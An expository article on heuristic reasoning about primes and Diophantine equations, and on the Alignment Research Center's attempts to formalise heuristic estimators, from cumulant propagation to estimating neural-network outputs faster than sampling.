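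Hensley and Richards looked for an admissible pattern that fits into y consecutive numbers and has more members than there are primes up to y. They started with the numbers from −y/2 to y/2 and kept those whose absolute value is prime. Because primes are denser among small numbers, this set has about 0.69 × y/(ln y)² more members than there are primes up to y. It is not yet admissible, but they showed that one can make it admissible without using up the surplus. If the first conjecture is true, the pattern occurs infinitely often with all its members prime, and each occurrence is a counterexample to the second.

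One such pattern has 447 members within 3,159 consecutive numbers, while there are only 446 primes up to 3,159. Nobody has found primes in this arrangement, and the first conjecture suggests that such primes first appear between 10^174 and 10^1198.

Number theorists generally accept the first conjecture and reject the second. The support for the second is that primes thin out on average and that it holds in small cases, but it concerns the most crowded intervals, where averages are a poor guide. The first takes account of which arrangements of primes divisibility allows. Hardy and Littlewood had that information when they proposed both conjectures, but it took about fifty years for anyone to notice that the two conflict. The second remains open because the first is unproved.

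### Biases between remainders

In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leaving remainder 3 on division by 4 tend to outnumber those leaving remainder 1. Up to one million, 39,322 primes leave remainder 3 and 39,175 leave remainder 1. In the long run half of all primes leave each remainder, so one might expect each to be ahead about half the time. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that, among the primes up to x, remainder 3 leads for about 99.6 per cent of all x, measured on a logarithmic scale. They assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis and a further conjecture about the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions.

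This happens because the even split applies more accurately to a count that includes powers of primes, with each square p² counting as half a prime. The squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1 and take up part of that remainder's share. Primes with remainder 3 must therefore outnumber primes with remainder 1, on average by half the number of primes up to √x. At one million this gives a lead of 84, compared with the actual 147. Christiano and colleagues mention the argument in a footnote, where they give the bias as towards 1, but they correctly give it as towards 3 in their main text. They believe nobody recognised the argument until many decades after Chebyshev observed the bias.

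Squares of primes also help explain why ∫ dt/ln t usually overestimates the number of primes. The primes with squares up to 10^18 are those up to 10^9, and half their number is about 25 million, close to the estimate's excess of 22 million at 10^18. These corrections grow roughly as the square root of the upper limit and do not affect the leading estimates.

A much larger bias concerns consecutive primes. Primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and each ending is equally common in the long run. If consecutive primes were independent, the prime after one ending in 1 would end in each of these digits 25 per cent of the time. A later revision of *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) gives these counts for primes ending in 1 up to 2^34 (about 17 billion).

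| Last digit of the next prime | Number of cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,131,238 | 18.9 per cent |
| 3 | 55,962,283 | 29.3 per cent |
| 7 | 56,247,252 | 29.5 per cent |
| 9 | 42,391,953 | 22.2 per cent |

Part of the cause is that, after a prime ending in 1, the next prime can end in 1 only if the gap is at least 10, whereas gaps of 2 and 6 lead to 3 and 7, and 6 is the most common gap in this range. This effect fades as the average gap grows, but Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016) showed in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes* that the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture predicts a bias that fades more slowly. The conjecture's constant, averaged over all distances up to H, falls short of 1 by about (ln H)/(2H), and this shortfall is concentrated on multiples of 10, the distances that repeat a last digit. The resulting bias shrinks roughly like (ln ln x)/ln x,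 so the shares should all tend to 25 per cent, but far too slowly for any feasible computation to show it. The formula needed for the correction dates from 1923, more than ninety years before the bias became widely known.

### Fermat's cubes and Euler's fourth powers

Christiano and colleagues' own example of a drastic revision is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. With b no larger than a, the sum lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ. Of the aⁿ numbers in this range, a have the form aⁿ + bⁿ and about (2^(1/n) − 1) × a are nth powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for a given a is about (2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n − 2). They also treat different values of a as independent and obtain the following probabilities.

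| Exponent n | Estimated probability that a solution exists | Actual solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 per cent | none |
| 4 | 2.8 per cent | none |
| 5 | 0.14 per cent | none |

For fourth powers, further arguments change the estimate only moderately. Ruling out a = 6 by direct calculation lowers it to 2.3 per cent, and leaving out multiples of smaller solutions lowers it to 1.4 per cent. Accounting for the uneven spacing of fourth powers then raises it to 1.7 per cent, and accounting for their remainders modulo 5 raises it to 2.2 per cent.

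For cubes, the expected number of solutions grows without limit, but so slowly that only about three should have a and b up to a million. Finding none has a probability of about 5 per cent, which is suspicious but not decisive. The relation missing from the estimate is an identity. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³.

Any solution would therefore lead to a much larger one, which would lead to another, so solutions of different sizes are not independent. The identity alone does not exclude solutions, but according to Christiano and colleagues, a more careful analysis shows that every large solution arises from smaller ones in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. Mathematicians knew the identity centuries before anyone proved the full theorem, and long before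 Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam published a probabilistic analysis of the problem in 1971.

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers either. There are about N³ choices of a, b and c up to N, and numbers near N⁴ are fourth powers with a frequency of about 1/(4N³), so each doubling of N adds about the same expected number of solutions. As with cubes, the heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. This time it was right. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest counterexample:

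95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Until then, searches had found no solution to either equation, so they could not show that the heuristic was wrong for cubes but right for Euler's fourth powers.

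## Attempts to turn such reasoning into a formal system

In each of these cases, people had to judge which relations between numbers mattered. Proofs require less judgement because a program can check them. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and reports whether the statement is true, false, or not settled by the proof. ARC's heuristic estimator would instead take a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and would always return a number, which would be a default guess if there were no arguments. Like a proof checker, it would not have to find the arguments itself.

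An estimator has to combine arguments that suggest different answers, whereas one valid proof settles a question. The twin prime corrections for different primes are multiplied together, but nobody knows a rule for combining arguments that works in general. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network of points joined by weighted one-way links. They estimate the total weight of all round trips that visit every point once, where the weight of a trip is the product of the weights of its links. One argument uses the links that leave each point and another uses the links that arrive, and the two estimates can differ in sign. By presuming independence once more, they obtained a combined estimate that was better for many kinds of random network. It was worse than using neither argument when a few links had very large weights. A random selection of links then often contains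 the same link twice, which violates both the condition that one link leaves each point and the condition that one link arrives there. They had to notice this problem before they could correct for it.

### Six properties

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that they want any estimator to have:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up, so the estimate of 2X + 3Y is twice the estimate of X plus three times the estimate of Y.
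- If someone can prove that X is not negative, some argument keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments come with it.
- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The conditions about irrelevant arguments and unrelated quantities are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think". In 2022 ARC knew of no estimator with all six properties. Simple candidates fail, such as an estimator that always returns the midpoint between the best proven bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so they add up to 1. But the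 midpoint rule estimates each product as 1/2, for a total of 2.

The list does not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because even an ideal estimator could not guarantee that. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the new estimate is worse than the old one. Someone can therefore mislead an estimator by choosing which true arguments to give it.

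### A test with twin primes below 2^256

ARC also wants an estimator to accept the heuristic arguments that mathematicians find convincing, but not spurious ones. One of its examples is the number of twin primes below 2^256. The Hardy–Littlewood formula gives about 4.9 × 10^72, while the uncorrected N/(ln N)² gives 3.7 × 10^72. An estimator passes the test if someone can translate the usual argument into its formal language so that the estimate is near the accepted value and stays there, whatever other arguments anyone adds. The translation has to include the corrections for small primes, because otherwise adding a valid argument about odd numbers would change the estimate.

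The test does not require a definition of a spurious argument. A large change to the twin prime estimate would be a major surprise in number theory, so Christiano and colleagues treat any argument that causes one as probably spurious. An estimator could pass the test by having the accepted answers built in, so they planned to keep a private collection of examples.

The test is only as reliable as the mathematicians' confidence. If it had included Fermat's equation for cubes before anyone noticed the identity that links the equation's solutions, an estimator that correctly accounted for the identity would have failed it. Twin primes are a safer choice because the formula has held up under a century of scrutiny and agrees with the counts up to 10^18.

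### Why the Cramér model is not enough

The Cramér model already turns questions about primes into exact questions about a random set, but its scope is narrow, and ARC does not accept it as a general formal system for heuristic arguments. In ARC's survey of open problems in number theory, the model supported only about 30 per cent of the conjectures, and a similar heuristic for equations in whole numbers supported about 6 per cent. Christiano and colleagues thought that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent, and that an expert could do so for more than 90 per cent. Most of the exceptions were too technical for them to assess. If these figures are roughly right, about half of the convincing arguments fit neither standard method. They could not check how often equally convincing arguments would support false conclusions.

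Mathematicians also decide informally which questions about primes to trust the model on, and the model contains no rule for this. ARC wants a program to make that decision.

The corrections create a further problem if one can prove any property of the primes and then replace the primes with a random set that has this property. That would handle odd numbers correctly, but it would also support almost any conclusion. For example, the primes up to N provably have the property of "either being exactly the primes up to N or containing no twin pairs". A random set is far more likely to contain no twin pairs than to match the primes exactly, so almost all random sets with this property contain none, and the corrected model would predict that there are no twin primes. Andrew Granville's version of the model avoids this because he chose a sensible correction, but ARC wants to formalise the kind of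 judgement he used to choose it.

Logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them with experience. It can learn from earlier numbers to predict whether a pattern holds for the next one. According to Christiano and colleagues, it would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when given the heuristic argument for it. It would eventually rely on such arguments, but only after many of them had made good predictions.

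### Reasons and samples

Another way to estimate the number of twin primes below 2^256 is to test random numbers. About one in 23,600 should begin a pair, so 24 million tests would find about 1,000 pairs and give the total to within a few per cent. ARC calls this an inductive estimate, because it assumes that the untested numbers resemble the tested ones. A deductive estimate, such as the Hardy–Littlewood one, works forward from the definition of the quantity.

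ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example of the difference. Suppose that a program takes n binary digits as input, that a simple argument puts its average output at 0, and that it outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A deductive estimator would return 100/2^n, because the 100 results give it no grounds for changing its estimate for the other inputs. The deductive answer looks perverse, and Christiano and colleagues agree that sensible reasoning needs both kinds of evidence. They study the deductive kind on its own because it might show why a result holds. Sampling works just as well on a program scrambled beyond understanding, so it cannot reveal anything about how the program works.

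They apply this to primes. They think that if the twin prime conjecture is true, it is probably true because of the heuristic argument, and that there need not be a further fact about primes that explains it. They have no formal definition of "because", and they accept that a statement can have more than one sufficient explanation. Their own derivation of the prime number theorem is grounds for caution, since it shows that an argument can lead to the right answer without explaining why that answer is right.

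### Whether every pattern has a reason

Suppose someone checked primes beyond a certain point and never found another twin pair. The observations would soon outweigh the heuristic argument. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that there would then have to be a deductive argument that everyone had overlooked, and more generally that mathematicians will eventually find a heuristic explanation for every lasting numerical regularity.

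They base this on their impression of the history of mathematics. They argue that most well-studied regularities now have an explanation, and that a determined effort to explain one that doesn't would very likely succeed within months or years. Chebyshev's bias, which they use as an example, went unexplained for many decades, perhaps despite determined efforts. The best candidate they know for an exception is the consistency of strong systems of axioms. There are infinitely many possible proofs, so a naive heuristic suggests that one of them should reach a contradiction, and it is unclear what heuristic argument would explain why none does.

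The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a similar belief the "no-coincidence principle". In 2025 Eric Neyman of ARC stated a version precise enough to prove or refute, called the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn different strings of 3n binary digits into different strings of the same length. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If a circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 2^n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so about 2^n of them would. For n = 10, that is about 1,000 inputs, and the probability that there are none is about e^(−1,000).

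Some circuits nevertheless have no such input. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that, for every such circuit, accepts some reasonably short piece of advice, but accepts no advice for 99 per cent of random circuits. The advice serves as an explanation. It need not be a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept advice for a few circuits. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and a proof would not by itself show how to find the advice.

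### Circuits and cumulants

Logic circuits are also where ARC began building estimators. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random, and the simplest method treats the inputs to every gate as independent. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three inputs, in which two AND gates feed a final gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. Each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so independence gives

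3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64,

or about 47 per cent. The true figure is 25 per cent, because the two AND gates share an input and tend to agree. The first estimate for twin primes contains the same kind of mistake, since n and n + 2 share their remainder modulo 2.

Cumulant propagation, ARC's best attempt in 2022, tracks such correlations. It works on circuits that add and multiply real numbers, with inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Cumulants are statistics that include the mean, variance and covariance, as well as measures of interaction among three or more quantities. The method calculates the cumulants of each new quantity in the circuit from those of earlier ones. An argument is a list of the cumulants to track, and the method sets all the others to zero. Setting them to zero extends the presumption of independence from pairs of quantities to larger groups.

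The method has all the desired properties except respect for proofs. Suppose that X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, that X and Y have covariance 0.9, and that Y and Z do too. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2 × Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 × Cov(X, Z).

If the argument does not mention X and Z together, the method sets their covariance to zero and estimates the average of a square as −1.2, which is impossible because squares cannot be negative. X and Z both follow Y closely, so their covariance must be at least 0.62. A natural guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42. ARC could repair this case by tracking every pair, but this would slow the calculation. For interactions among more quantities, it knew of no repair that avoided an exponential slowdown. Replacing negative estimates with zero would throw away information, and under a simple version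 of that rule, the estimate of a sum would no longer always equal the sum of the estimates.

### Unpredictable errors

In 2024 ARC proposed another condition in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, that an estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors. For example, suppose it is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before it computes any digits, it estimates each one as 4.5, so its estimate of the sum is 90. The digit for 101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for 102 is 4, which lowers it back to 90. But before computing that second digit, the estimator should give 90.5 as the expected value of its next estimate. If it gave any other value, it should already have changed its current estimate.

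Stating this condition requires the estimator to estimate its own output, which causes difficulties. The researchers therefore tried a version that requires the errors to average to zero over a chosen collection of problems. They rejected it after running into obstacles on two standard problems, even with small sets of simple arguments. ARC left open how to state the condition correctly.

### Competing with sampling

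By 2025 ARC had adopted a more measurable goal. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any neural network, a deductive estimator given a suitable explanation can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can in about the same time. The explanation can be at most about as long as the network's description. ARC also requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

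The twin prime test requires an estimate to withstand misleading arguments, but this goal does not. ARC no longer asks the estimator to check whether the explanation is true, because it expects to build the explanation alongside the network during training and can judge the result by its accuracy.

ARC's first experimental paper was about rare outputs of language models. According to the later talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the network's internals beat plain sampling. The team then turned to simpler networks. By the end of 2025 it had estimators that competed with sampling on several random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

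The main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to them. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used a refined form of cumulant propagation on networks with random weights. Their algorithm estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, the algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the number of units in each layer. The proof covers networks whose fixed function is a polynomial, and they tested other functions by experiment.

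With 256 units per layer, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order made the algorithm worse than sampling. The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 2 in a million with a typical error below 30 per cent, whereas that many samples would usually contain no such event.

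These reductions are in arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because nobody has optimised the code. The algorithm also depends on the weights being random. Training can create specific interactions among many units, which a method that keeps only low-order cumulants would miss. ARC hopes that extra advice, updated at each step of training, could specify these interactions, but has not yet built such a system.

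Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes its plan as two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

### What is still missing for primes

None of these systems can take the Hardy–Littlewood argument and return the twin prime estimate. The question would fit ARC's framework. A circuit can take the 256 binary digits of n and output 1 if n and n + 2 are both prime, and the number of such n is then 2^256 times the fraction of inputs that give 1. The hard part is finding the right correlations. Whether n is odd depends only on its last digit, but its remainder modulo 3 depends on all 256. A method that looked only at correlations among a few digits would find the factor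 of 2 and miss the factor of 3/4. An argument would have to point out the remainders modulo 3 and modulo every larger prime. It would also have to supply the prime number theorem or a heuristic substitute.

Another objection is that twin primes are a misleading model for such a system. A number theorist uses logic to work out the remainders and ordinary probability to multiply the frequencies. Using these two familiar methods one after the other does not show that a single theory contains both.

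Circuits give a better reason to look for a formal system. A short proof shows that a circuit testing whether n(n + 1) is odd always outputs 0. If a circuit instead scrambles its input thoroughly and tests whether 256 bits of the result are all zero, we expect it to output 1 on about one in 2^256 inputs, but for a statistical reason. A large circuit may contain many parts of both kinds that feed into one another, so a complete explanation of its behaviour would need to combine proofs and probabilities. Even then, some explanations may be impossible to find in practice, because cryptographers can build circuits whose behaviour depends on a hidden key.
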